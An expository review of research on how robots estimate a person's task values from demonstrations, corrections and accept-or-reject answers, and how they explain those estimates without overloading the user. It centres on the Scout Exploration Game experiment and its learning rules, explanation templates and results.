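# How Robots Can Explain Their Estimate of Human Values Without Overloading the User

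## What it means for a robot to show its estimate of a person's values

Some robots learn a task from the person they work for, by watching her do it or by taking her corrections. From this, the robot estimates how much she cares about each goal of the task, such as finishing quickly or keeping a cup upright. This is the robot's value estimate, and it covers only the goals of that task, not her ethics or politics. Researchers in human-robot interaction and in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, want robots to show people this estimate and use it to justify their plans. But every explanation takes time and mental effort from someone who usually has something else to do.

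*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a case that shows why a user would want to see the robot's estimate. Someone is teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. She cares about a laptop on the table, but she can't attend to everything at once. She concentrates on keeping the cup level and avoiding collisions, so her demonstrations pass the laptop at widely varying distances. Later, working alone, the robot holds the cup level but carries it too close to the laptop. The demonstrations gave it no reason to do otherwise, because someone who didn't care about the laptop could have produced the same range of distances. The teacher finds out what the robot concluded only when it carries the coffee over the keyboard.

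### How a robot turns behaviour into weights

The robot needs its estimate in a form it can plan with. The usual form is a reward function, a rule that scores states of the world so that the robot can search for the plan with the highest total. Most work on explaining value estimates uses a simple kind, the weighted sum:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

Here s is a state, or where the arm, the cup and the laptop are at one moment. φ(s) is the list of features, which are measurable aspects of the task such as the cup's tilt or its distance from the laptop, and w is a list with one weight for each feature. To score a whole path, the robot adds up R over the states along it.

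Suppose there are two features, levelness and distance from the laptop, and score each path just once to keep the sums short. A direct path gets 0.9 for levelness and 0.2 for distance. A detour gets 0.8 and 0.7. With weights of 5 and 0.5 the direct path wins, 4.6 to 4.35. Raise the laptop's weight to 2 and the detour wins, 5.4 to 4.9. Doubling both weights would change neither result, so a weight means something only beside the other weights. (This already makes trouble for explanations: "the laptop has weight 0.5" is useless to a person who doesn't know what else is on the list.)

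Nobody hands the robot w. It has to work backwards from what people do, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many methods for this share one recipe. Treat whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, and assume that she usually, though not always, picks options with high reward:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β · R(choice))

The number β sets how reliably she chooses the option that best fits her values. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she almost always chooses the best option. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to raise its belief in whichever weights make her choice likely. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to have a laptop weight of 0, meaning she doesn't care about the distance from the laptop, or 2, meaning she does. It offers her two paths that differ only in that one is a unit farther from the laptop. With β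 = 1, a person who doesn't care takes the farther path half the time, and a person who cares takes it 88% of the time. If she takes the farther path, the robot's belief that she cares rises only from 50% to 64%.

The set of options differs from method to method. In a comparison there are two, and the person sees both. In a demonstration the options are all the paths she could have shown, and in a correction they are all the pushes she could have given the arm. With an off switch, the options are to turn the robot off or let it carry on. A demonstration usually rules out more weights than a comparison does. Jeon and colleagues use the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If the person compares two paths that both reach the goal, her choice gives no information about how much she wants the goal reached.

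Corrections have a particularly simple version. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, had people push a robot arm in the middle of a task, and updated the weights like this:

new w = old w + α · (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

If the push brings the cup closer to the table, the robot increases the weight on closeness to the table, and the constant α controls the size of the increase. But people are clumsy with robot arms. The same push may accidentally tilt the cup, and then the robot also wrongly learns that she likes it tilted. Losey and colleagues therefore updated only the weight of the feature that the person most probably meant to change.

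Their robot also kept only the most probable set of weights, because tracking its full uncertainty was too slow to do in real time. A robot built that way can report its weights but not how certain it is of them, which is what the teacher in the coffee case needed to know. Merker and colleagues' model explains why. It multiplies each weight by the attention the teacher gave to that feature, so the demonstrations look the same whether the weight or the attention is zero.

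All of this assumes that someone has already given the robot the right features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, doubt that this will hold in practice. For example, a factory arm with no feature for the angle of a chair leg can't represent that anyone cares about it. Their robot instead learns the reward with a neural network. This avoids the problem of missing features but makes the robot's estimate harder to explain, because the numbers inside the network don't correspond to anything a user would recognise as caring about the chair leg.

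### What the person thinks the robot has learned

The person's actual weights are w*, and the robot's estimate of them is ŵ. A third quantity is what the person believes ŵ to be. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) describes the gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned, and notes that most earlier research handled learning and communication separately.

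Learning algorithms are meant to bring ŵ closer to w*, while explanations are meant to bring the person's picture of ŵ closer to ŵ. Either can succeed without the other. If the coffee robot had correctly estimated how much the laptop matters to its teacher but she doubted it, she would keep giving demonstrations the robot didn't need. If the robot clearly explains a wrong estimate, the estimate stays wrong until she corrects it. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) point out that the same measure of similarity between two reward functions can test how well the robot learned from the person or how well the person understood the robot. Readers of these studies have to check which one was tested.

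(The true weights w* are something of an idealisation too. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) treats human values as dynamic, competing and sensitive to context. A fixed list of weights for carrying coffee is a small and unusually tidy corner of that.)

The person's picture of ŵ matters even though the robot is the one learning, and the formal reason comes from the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined this as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same payoff. The human's reward function sets that payoff, and only she knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. She does better when the robot understands her, so she has a reason to teach it, although the rules don't require her to.

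In their small example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, and the robot initially has no reason to think she prefers either. Her best choice on her own turn is to make two staples. But a robot that assumes she chose optimally for that turn can tell only that she prefers staples, not by how much, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

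The action that does the task best may not be the one that teaches it best, and which action teaches best depends on what the robot would otherwise conclude. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one optimal pair of strategies for the human and robot uses nothing from the game's history except the current state of the world and the robot's belief about the reward. The human's best move therefore depends on the robot's belief, which she can't see.

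Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoided this problem by assuming that the human can compute the robot's belief or infer it from the robot's actions. Without an assumption like this, the reasoning never stops, because she needs a belief about its belief, it needs a belief about hers, and so on. In their simulated kitchen, a robot helps a human cook a meal without knowing which recipe she wants. With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right one 97% of the time when the human chose her actions with the robot's belief in mind and the robot expected her to, and 46% of the time when she acted as though the robot already knew the recipe. The human was also simulated, and in these runs she acted fairly consistently. When her actions were much noisier, the success rates fell to 29% and 24%. The 97% also depended partly on her perfect knowledge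 of the robot's belief, which real people don't have.

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, concluded that a robot should report its beliefs, because keeping track of them throughout an interaction may be beyond human cognitive limits. The robot already has the estimate, and watching it work is a poor substitute for a report because its behaviour reveals only the parts that are relevant to the present situation. For example, a teacher who watches the robot work on a table without a laptop learns nothing about what it believes about laptops.

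### Weights, objects and reasons for plans

Some robots infer what a person wants without forming a value estimate of this kind. In shared autonomy, the robot blends a person's steering with its own action towards the goal it infers, and in much of that work the only unknown is which object or place the person is heading for. The robot can easily show that guess by lighting up the object, and the person can usually spot a wrong guess within seconds, when the arm drifts towards the wrong cup. Weights are harder to show, and errors in them are harder to spot. There are several weights, they matter only in relation to one another, and an error can go unnoticed until two features conflict. Weights also carry over to new situations, which is the reason for learning them. Losey and colleagues give the example of a robot that a person corrects towards one table and that then moves closer to a second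 table as well. A mistaken weight would carry over in the same way. A display that works for "I think you want the red cup" may therefore not work for a set of weights.

A report of the estimate also differs from a plan justification, which explains why the robot proposes a particular action given its estimate. The robot reports its estimate when it says "I put little weight on distance from the laptop," and justifies a plan when it says "I suggest the direct path, because it keeps the cup steadier and I put little weight on distance from the laptop." *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes one system in which both matter, the robot scouts built for the Scout Exploration Game.

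People can accept a justification for the wrong reasons. In the two-path sum above, every laptop weight below 1 favours the direct path, so a user who agrees with the plan tells the robot little about the weight. Sanneman and Shah warn of the reverse failure, in which a person can understand every feature and weight but still be unable to work out what the robot will do.

### What an explanation costs

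Mental workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has available, so the workload of an explanation depends on who is reading it and what else they are doing. *Lunar base agent-based modeling* quotes the original account of the measure, in which workload "emerges from the interaction" of the task, the circumstances and the operator's skill and perceptions. A list of six weights may take an engineer at a desk little effort but overload someone who is steering a second robot.

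The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s. NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Only some of these concern thinking, so the overall score can hide how mentally demanding a task was.

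Researchers weigh workload against situation awareness, a term from aviation and other human-factors research for how well a person understands what is going on. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah adopt Mica Endsley's definition, which describes three levels of awareness as perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The coffee teacher might notice a low number beside "laptop" on a screen (the first level), realise that the robot will move closer to the laptop to keep the cup steadier (the second), and foresee trouble tomorrow, when the laptop will be in the middle of the table (the third). A display can help a person perceive the relevant elements without helping them comprehend or project.

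People can welcome greater awareness even when gaining it takes effort. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants whose awareness was raised reported more effort, but also less frustration and a better opinion of their own performance. Averaging all six ratings would have obscured these opposing effects.

An explanation draws on the same limited mental capacity as the user's task. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah write that a person given too much information may take in only part of the explanation or none of it. Some of the earlier experiments they surveyed found that information about an AI system's workings lowered workload, because people no longer had to hunt for what they needed. Others found that it raised workload or had little effect. These results show that saying less isn't always easier on the user, but the experiments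 covered many kinds of system and measured workload in different ways, so they don't settle how a robot's report of its value estimate will affect workload.

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, named the process in which a robot learns a person's values while explaining its estimate of them. In a doctoral thesis with the same main title, Sanneman (2023) describes it as a two-way process of communication and inference. The robot infers the person's weights from her actions, then explains what it has inferred. She uses the explanation to understand the robot's estimate, find errors and teach it accordingly. Sanneman also considers workload and situation awareness in designing these explanations. This matters because the person has to interpret them while doing her own job. If an explanation is too long for her to take in, she has to guess the robot's estimate from the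 way its arm moves.

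## How one robot team infers values and composes its explanations

Yuan and colleagues built a working version of the loop that Sanneman later described. Their robots estimate a person's weights from her answers, explain the plans based on that estimate, and revise both the estimate and the wording of their messages when she responds. The robots operate in a computer game, and their inference is simple enough to work through by hand.

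### The Scout Exploration Game

The player commands three robot scouts that must find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. They start from a base in the bottom right corner and head for a destination in the upper left. Scouts can see what a tile holds only when they are close to it. They can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles, and collecting gold bricks, which count as resources. These goals compete because, for example, collecting a brick off the route takes extra time.

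Each of the four goals has a weight, which is its share of a total of 1. A share already takes the other goals into account, which avoids the problem with telling someone that "the laptop has weight 0.5". At the start, the game gives the player her weights as a mission, shown in a panel on the screen but hidden from the scouts. Yuan and colleagues wrote seven missions, of which four have one dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and one gives weight to every goal except resources. Because the player is given her values and doesn't have to work them out, the researchers can check the scouts' estimate against an exact answer, which they couldn't do with someone's real wishes about a coffee cup.

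Every round, the three scouts each propose a path, and the player accepts or rejects each proposal, so she has eight possible replies. She can't steer the scouts or type instructions to them. If she accepts a proposal, the scout follows that path unless something blocks it. If she rejects it, the scouts revise their estimate and follow a new plan without asking again. Yuan and colleagues ruled out repeated proposals because a player who could keep refusing until she liked the path would in effect be steering the robots.

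In each round, the scouts observe the map and update their beliefs about it, send their proposals and explanations, update the weights from the player's reply, and then move (Gao, 2022, *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*). A typical game had about 16 rounds with proposals, which gave the scouts roughly fifty yes-or-no answers to learn from.

The player sees a coloured line on a half-empty map and has to decide whether it serves her mission, but she cannot check the plans herself. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the scouts' planning problem has about 10¹²⁶ possible courses of play, roughly a thousand times as many as chess, while the player's replies make up about 10¹⁶.

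### From an answer to new weights

To evaluate a plan, the scouts simulate it to the end of the game and record how far it meets each of the four goals, which gives the plan four features. Much of the map is still hidden, so they run the simulation on many guesses about the hidden tiles and average the results. The plan's score is the weighted sum ŵ·f, where f is the plan's features and ŵ is the scouts' estimated weights. With 400 tiles and three scouts, Yuan and colleagues count 400³ possible plans, or 64 million. The scouts search a smaller set built with rules of thumb.

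Because the scouts score plans with a weighted sum, they need only the average of their belief about each weight to find the best plan. They store only these averages, so like Losey and colleagues' robot arm, they keep no record of how certain they are. They start with 0.25 for every goal because they have no information about the mission, and they would store the same four numbers if they had become certain that the player cared about all four goals equally.

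The scouts learn from her replies with the recipe that Jeon, Milli and Dragan described, applied to a choice between two options. For each proposal, the probability that she accepts is

P(accept) = exp(β ŵ·f₊) / [exp(β ŵ·f₊) + exp(β ŵ·f₋)]

where f₊ holds the features of the plans that include the proposal and f₋ the features of the plans that leave it out. The better the plans with the proposal are by her weights, the likelier she is to accept it, and β sets how consistently she does so. (The published formula adds up the features over each group of plans and doesn't divide by the number of plans, so a larger group would get larger totals. The example below treats the two sets of features as comparable.)

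After her reply, the scouts shift the weights in the direction that makes the reply more probable:

- if she accepts, ŵ changes by η β (1 − P)(f₊ − f₋)
- if she rejects, ŵ changes by η β P (f₋ − f₊)

The step size η is a small constant. When there are three proposals, the scouts add the three changes together, then move to the nearest set of weights that has no negative entries and sums to 1.

Suppose a scout proposes a fast route that skips most other things. In the order time, devices, exploration and resources, the features are (0.8, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) with the proposal and (0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3) without it. Let β be 5 and η be 0.05, and let the weights still be 0.25 each. The plans with the fast route score 0.35 and the plans without it score 0.45. The difference is −0.1, which β turns into −0.5, so the scouts expect her to accept with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 0.38. (They would seldom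 propose a route that they expected her to refuse, but a surprising answer shows the update best.)

She accepts. The features differ by (0.4, −0.4, −0.2, −0.2), and the scouts multiply this by 0.05 × 5 × 0.62, where 0.62 is the probability they had assigned to her refusing. The weights change by (0.062, −0.062, −0.031, −0.031), so their total falls 0.062 short of 1. Adding a quarter of the shortfall to each weight gives about (0.33, 0.20, 0.23, 0.23), so the scouts now estimate that time matters most to her.

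The scouts are not very sure of this. If the same proposal came up again, they would still give her only a 0.45 probability of accepting it. If she had refused the first time, the weights would have moved less, to about (0.20, 0.28, 0.26, 0.26), because the scouts already thought a refusal likely. They also couldn't have told why she refused. She might have wanted the devices investigated and cared nothing for gold, but the update would have raised the weights on devices, exploration and resources together, and the scouts would have needed later answers to separate them.

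### Why she gave this answer and not another

So far the scouts take an answer literally, as a sign of how much the player likes a proposal. But a player who knows that the scouts are learning may choose her answers to teach them. Yuan and colleagues compare this with the way people understand ordinary speech. If someone says she likes warm coffee, a listener can infer that she probably doesn't like it hot, because otherwise she would have said "hot".

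The second level of the update applies this to the eight possible replies. The scouts work out where each reply would have taken their weights under the first-level rule. They then assume that the player tends to pick the reply that brings them closest to her true weights, w*:

q(reply) ∝ exp(−β₂ ‖ŵ after that reply − w*‖²)

The constant β₂ sets how reliably she picks the most helpful one. In a doctoral dissertation, Yuan (2022), in *Communicative Learning*, derives the rule that follows from this. The scouts look for weights that make two things probable at once, that she would like these proposals and that she would choose this reply in order to teach. They multiply the two probabilities, take the logarithm and find the direction in which it rises fastest. The unknown weights largely cancel, which leaves

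new ŵ = ŵ + η g(her reply) + 2β₂η² [g(her reply) − average g]

Here g is the first-level direction of change for a given reply, before the scouts multiply it by η. The average is over all eight replies, weighted by q. The last term is close to zero if her reply implies much the same change as the alternatives, and the scouts adjust their estimate further if it implies a different one.

The averaging still requires q, which depends on w*, and w* is what the scouts are trying to find. Yuan therefore uses the weights that the first-level update has just produced as a stand-in for w*. Because those weights came from the player's actual reply, that reply always matches the stand-in exactly, and the scouts always conclude that she gave the most helpful reply available.

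The example has one proposal, so she can reply in only two ways. With β₂ set to 10, another invented number, the scouts calculate a probability of 0.56 that she would accept if she were choosing her reply to teach them. The second step is then about 70% as large as the first, and the weight on time ends up at 0.38 instead of 0.33. With one proposal, the second level has roughly the same effect as a larger step size, but with three it can also change how much each of her answers counts.

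This model credits the player with a good deal. To choose her reply in the way it describes, she would have to know the scouts' current weights, know their first-level rule, and compare eight possible updates in every round. Yuan and colleagues stop the reasoning there, so that she reasons about the scouts' first-level learning and nobody goes a step further. They cite research suggesting that people can manage this depth. Even so, she can't see the scouts' weights unless the scouts reveal them, and that makes the explanations part of the inference as well as a courtesy to the user. In the experiment, the scouts used the same second-level update with players who received no explanations at all, as though those players knew the weights too. (The scouts did end up with better estimates when players received explanations.)

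Most of the evidence that the second level helps comes from outside the scout experiment. Yuan tested learners on other problems with a simulated teacher and found that a learner with a similar second level converged within 2,000 steps, while a learner without one made only limited progress on most of the problems. The scout experiment varied the explanations but not the update, so it doesn't show how much the second level adds in 16 rounds with a real person.

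### Why the scouts propose their best plan

A learner that can choose its own questions usually picks the one with the greatest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. For a yes-or-no question, this tends to be one whose answer it can't predict. If the scouts assign equal probability to acceptance and refusal, her answer can provide up to one bit of information. If they assign acceptance a probability of 0.9, it can provide at most 0.47 bits on average.

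The scouts propose the plan that scores highest by their current estimate, rather than the most informative one. Yuan and colleagues argue that the most informative proposal is usually also the most uncertain, so a player who keeps getting such proposals may decide that the scouts are unreliable. Such proposals would also mislead her about the estimate, because they aren't what the scouts would choose. The highest-scoring plan reflects the estimate, so if all three proposals ignore the suspicious devices and devices matter in her mission, she can see that the estimate is wrong and correct it.

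The update rule suits this policy well. When the scouts are 90% sure that she will accept a plan, the change in the weights is proportional to 0.1 if she accepts and 0.9 if she refuses. A correct estimate therefore changes little while she keeps accepting, and a wrong one changes a lot as soon as she refuses.

When a plan is good for more than one reason, the scouts learn little from a player accepting it. If a fast route happens to pass three gold bricks, a player who wants speed and a player who wants gold would both accept it. A question designed to separate time from gold would show sooner which one the player wants. In Yuan and colleagues' study, all players dealt with scouts that proposed their best plan. The study didn't compare this policy with asking such questions, so the case for it rests on the paper's argument about trust and transparency.

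### How the scouts word an explanation

A line on the map shows the player where a scout would go, and a separate component composes messages that explain why. This component handles content and phrasing separately. The planner supplies the content, which covers what the scouts have observed, the state of the game, and the value estimate. The phrasing comes from templates, which are sentences with gaps to fill.

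One template produces the message that a scout's path is "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time". Another produces a trade-off, for example that Scout 1 is prioritizing saving time over exploration and resources. The first justifies the plan but doesn't reveal much about the scouts' estimate of the player's values. The scout fills in this template by ranking its sampled paths by time saved, and the same path could rank near the top whether the scouts' weight on time was 0.4 or 0.9. The trade-off is more useful to a player who wants to check the weights, because it also names the goals that the scouts gave lower priority.

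Each template has labels for its properties, such as whether the message has a target or is counterfactual, meaning it refers to what would happen otherwise. The best template depends on what kind of message this player finds useful. The scouts can't observe that, and it may change during the game, as when someone wants a lot of detail at first and less later. So Yuan and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, which is a statistical model of something unobserved that changes from step to step and produces visible evidence at each step. In such a model, each state depends only on the one before. Here, the hidden state is the player's preference among explanations, and the evidence is the satisfaction rating she gives after every round.

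In a much simplified example with invented numbers, a player prefers either detailed or short messages, and the scouts initially consider each preference equally likely. They send her a detailed message, and she gives it a low rating. Players who prefer detail rate such a message low 30% of the time, and players who prefer short messages do so 70% of the time, so her rating raises the scouts' belief that she prefers short messages from 50% to 70%. If there is a 10% chance that a preference flips between rounds, the belief for the next round is 66%, and the scouts choose a shorter template. A second low rating after another detailed message would have raised the belief further.

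The ratings measure how helpful the player finds the explanations, but not whether she understands them. To check understanding, the researchers asked players after every second proposal to set four sliders to what they believed the scouts' current weights were. They kept those answers for their own analysis and gave the composer only the satisfaction ratings, so a player who enjoyed breezy messages but had the weights badly wrong would have kept receiving breezy messages. A composer that used the slider settings could have aimed its next message at her mistake, although setting four sliders takes more effort than giving a rating.

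The composer also shortens messages it has to repeat. Yuan and colleagues call the short versions "ritualized", after a process that researchers have described in infants and apes. When two animals interact repeatedly, the first part of an action can become a signal for the whole. Many chimpanzees, for instance, invite another to play by raising an arm, which began as the start of a playful blow. People similarly shorten a message instead of repeating it in full. In the game, a scout that has already given its reason for one kind of plan can give the short form the next time.

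The comparison with chimpanzees is loose, because their signal develops through contact between two individuals, while Yuan and colleagues wrote the short forms in advance. A player who skimmed past the long version may not know what the short one stands for. *Learning How and Why* (Edmonds, 2021) describes an earlier version of the study in which a separate group of players received ritualized explanations. The 2022 experiment had no such group. It varied how much players were told but used the same composer for every explanation, so it can't show whether the short forms or the adaptation to ratings saved players effort.

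### What the inference takes for granted

The scouts can learn only values that four positive weights can express. In a weighted sum, the tenth gold brick is worth as much as the first, so the scouts would mistake a player who wanted only three bricks for one with a moderate interest in gold. Weights also can't be negative, so the scouts can't represent a player who wants them to stay away from the devices. Yuan and colleagues point out that the method can handle more complicated value functions by replacing the weighted sum and its gradient, without changing the rest of the algorithm. But the learned values would then be harder to explain, as they are with Mehta and Losey's neural network.

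The four goals are fixed in advance, so the scouts also face the problem of missing features. Suppose a player wants the scouts to stay close together and rejects every plan that separates them. The scouts can only interpret each refusal as evidence of how much she values time, devices, exploration or gold. Their explanations would then accurately describe an estimate that is unrelated to her reason.

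The acceptance model also assumes that the player judges each proposal separately. But she may refuse the second scout's detour to gold only because the first scout is already on its way there. The scouts would then lower their estimate of the weight she gives gold, although she cares about it as much as before.

Both levels also assume that the user cooperates. The first assumes that she accepts plans that fit her mission, and the second that she chooses her replies to teach the scouts. Someone who clicks "accept" three times to get on with the game does neither. Because the scouts treat whatever reply they receive as the most helpful one, a careless answer would push their estimate further in the wrong direction with the second level than with the first alone. The scouts also use the same model for every user. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a robot could replace it with one fitted to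 the individual after several games with her.

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops one of these assumptions, that the person knows what the robot currently believes. It builds on the assistance game and on Fisac and colleagues' version of it, in which the human can read the robot's belief. Li, Shi and colleagues call this unrealistic. In their model, the human has only an estimate of the robot's belief, which she improves by watching what the robot does.

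The method for this is a particle filter, which represents an uncertain quantity as a set of guesses. Each of the 100 guesses is a complete belief that the robot might hold about her preferences. After every round, the filter works out how each guess would have changed in light of the latest actions. It then gives more weight to the guesses under which the robot's observed action was likely, and redraws the set so that heavily weighted guesses are copied and the rest tend to drop out. The new set is her estimate of what the robot believes, and she uses it to choose her next action, including any teaching.

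The robot's inference still treats the human as someone who knows its belief, as in Fisac and colleagues' model. The new element is how she chooses her actions. To update its belief by Bayes' rule, the robot needs the probability of her action given what she thinks it believes. It has no access to what she thinks, so Li and colleagues use the robot's actual belief instead, on the grounds that the two will agree once the process has converged. This substitution is least accurate in the early rounds, when her picture of the robot is most mistaken and she most needs the robot to allow for that.

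Li and colleagues tested the method only with simulated humans, in a kitchen task and on a grid. It did better than three earlier methods, the most relevant of which allows for imperfect human choices but ignores what the human thinks the robot believes. However, when a method had its own way of valuing human and robot actions together, the simulated human used it to choose her actions. The new method was therefore tested with a simulated human who behaved as its designers had assumed, which a real person might not do.

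They also varied β, which sets how consistently the human picks good actions. At 0.5, her choices were so random that neither side's beliefs settled. At 1, 5 and 10, her estimate of the robot's belief matched the real one after about 260, 140 and 80 steps, respectively. Yet a match didn't guarantee that the robot had her preferences right. It learned them better at 5 than at 10, although the match was closer at 10. Li and colleagues infer that very rational people are worse at teaching. That is hard to reconcile with their model, in which a rational human considers how her actions will affect the robot's belief. Each result also averages only ten runs.

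Even the most consistent of these simulated humans needed about 80 steps to learn what the robot believed, because she could only infer it from the robot's actions. A player in the scout game answers about 16 rounds of proposals, so without explanations she would have far less behaviour to learn from.

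## What more detailed explanations achieved in the scout experiment

The scouts' learning rule assumes that the player knows the scouts' current estimate. Yuan and colleagues tested how well real players knew it, and whether longer explanations helped the scouts and players understand each other. The players were students at two University of California campuses who played in a web browser for course credit. The scouts planned and learned the same way for everyone, and only what they told the player differed.

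### Three versions of the same proposal

One group saw each path on the map with a bare description, such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory." A second group also got a one-sentence reason, such as the "top 1%" message about saving time. The third group got the same sentence and a separate panel with a full explanation of the plan's expected gains and losses and how the scouts' weights were changing. In one example, the scout "wants to save more time at the cost of map exploration" and of collecting resources.

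Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned each player to a group and to one of the seven missions. Players had to pass a test on the rules before playing. During the game, they rated the messages and set the sliders for the scouts' weights, and every fifth round they answered two questions about trust. Of the 167 students who passed the test, the researchers excluded 19 for failing attention checks and another 13 as statistical outliers. That left 135, with 45 in each group.

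### Scoring an estimate by its ranking

To judge the scouts' estimate, Yuan and colleagues ranked the four goals by weight, once according to the player's mission and once according to the scouts. They then calculated Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, written τ (tau), between the two rankings. Four goals make six pairs, and for each pair the rankings either agree or disagree about which goal matters more:

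τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

Suppose the mission's order of priorities is time, devices, exploration and resources. If the scouts' only mistake is to put exploration above devices, five of the six pairs are in the right order and one isn't, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

A ranking leaves out how much more one goal matters than another, and that difference can affect which plan the robot chooses. In the example where the coffee robot chooses between two paths, levelness ranks above distance from the laptop whether the weight on laptop distance is 0.5 or 2, but the robot takes a different path in each case.

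Ties between goals also lower the highest score the scouts can reach. Suppose a mission gives two goals 40% each and the other two 10% each. Only four of the six pairs of goals then have a correct order. Scouts that get all four right but never give two goals exactly equal weights score 0.67 by this formula, or 0.82 by a common variant that adjusts for ties. A score of 0.5 may therefore be closer to the best possible than it looks.

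### What the scouts learned

The correlation between the scouts' estimate and the player's mission reached about 0.2 with bare proposals, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Excluding ties, the scouts put 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The groups already differed a quarter of the way through the game, after about four rounds and a dozen yes-or-no answers, and they still differed at the end.

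Since the scouts used the same learning rule in every group, the improvement must have come from the players' answers. A player learns from the brief sentence which goal the path serves, and she can compare that goal with the mission on her screen.

Edmonds found a similar benefit in early data from 35 players, using the distance between the scouts' four weights and the mission's, a measure that does take the size of the weights into account. The scouts in that version proposed whichever plan they expected to change their estimate most, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on proposing the best plan.

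The difference between 0.4 and 0.5 was not statistically significant. Yuan and colleagues report "no difference" between the brief and full groups, while Gao, a co-author, more carefully writes "no significant difference". With 45 players in each group, a test like this reliably detects only gaps of about 0.6 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how much players within a group vary), so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the longer messages.

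### What the players learned, and how long it took

Yuan and colleagues scored the players in the same way, by comparing their slider settings with the scouts' actual estimate. Players who saw only proposals were no better at the end than at the start, even though being asked the slider question about seven times gave them a reason to think about it. Players with full explanations did best from the halfway point on. At the end, they were about one standard deviation ahead of the proposals-only group and half a standard deviation ahead of the brief group. The brief group was significantly ahead of the proposals-only group only at the end.

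| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' estimate against the mission (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| When players' knowledge of the estimate settled | no improvement | 75% of the game | 50% of the game |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time | 20.8 min | 22.5 min | 32.3 min |
| Approximate time per round | 81 s | 82 s | 120 s |

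The one-sentence explanation barely slowed players down. Those who got it took 1.7 minutes longer than the proposals-only group, but they also played one more round on average. The full explanation added about 37 seconds to every round, or almost ten minutes to the game. Playing times also varied most in that group, with a standard deviation of 10.7 minutes, compared with 6.3 for brief explanations and 4.5 for none, probably because some players read everything while others skimmed.

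Those ten minutes weaken the claim that full explanations work faster. Half of a 32.3-minute game is about 16 minutes, and three-quarters of a 22.5-minute game is about 17. If all rounds in a game took equally long, players with full explanations settled on a view of the scouts' estimate about four rounds sooner, but in hardly any less time. Their view was more accurate, and saving four rounds could matter a great deal if the robot might do something harmful in each of them. Full explanations offer much less to a user who is mainly short of time.

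It's also unclear how much of the players' improvement came from understanding. Only the full explanations included how the weights were changing, which nearly answers the slider question, so a player could do well by remembering what the panel showed. The comparison can't show which part of the longer message helped, the costs of the plan or the information about the weights. A single line with the four current weights might have worked as well and taken a few seconds to read, but no group saw one.

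A player could even score well without reading any explanation, by assuming that the scouts had understood her mission and setting the sliders to match it. Her score would then equal the scouts' own, which averaged about 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5 depending on her group. If everyone did this, the full-explanation group would score highest without knowing anything more about the scouts. Comparing the sliders with each player's mission, as well as with the scouts' estimate, would show how common this was. Yuan and colleagues put their data online as *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), so other researchers could check.

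### Why knowing more didn't make players better teachers

Players with full explanations knew the scouts' estimate better than players with brief ones, but the scouts didn't learn measurably more from the players with full explanations. Yuan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The players may have used up their attention on the map and on messages from three scouts, leaving none for turning the extra detail into better answers. Or the answers may have been too coarse, since a player choosing from only eight possible replies in a round can often find the best one with a limited understanding of the scouts' estimate.

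Given the scouts' learning rule, the coarse answers are a plausible cause. At the rule's first level, whether a player should accept a path depends on the path and her mission, not on the scouts' current estimate. Knowing the estimate helps her only if she chooses her replies to teach the scouts. Even then, a player who notices that the scouts give resources slightly too much weight can't tell them so. She can refuse the next path that collects gold, but her refusal also counts against the path's other benefits.

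There is less evidence that the players ran out of attention. Their better slider settings suggest that they took in some of the extra detail, so their attention would have had to run out between learning about the estimate and acting on it. Yuan and colleagues also reported no direct measure of workload. They asked players about their satisfaction, the scouts' weights, their trust and the game itself, but not about effort, and their list of supplementary materials includes no workload questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX.

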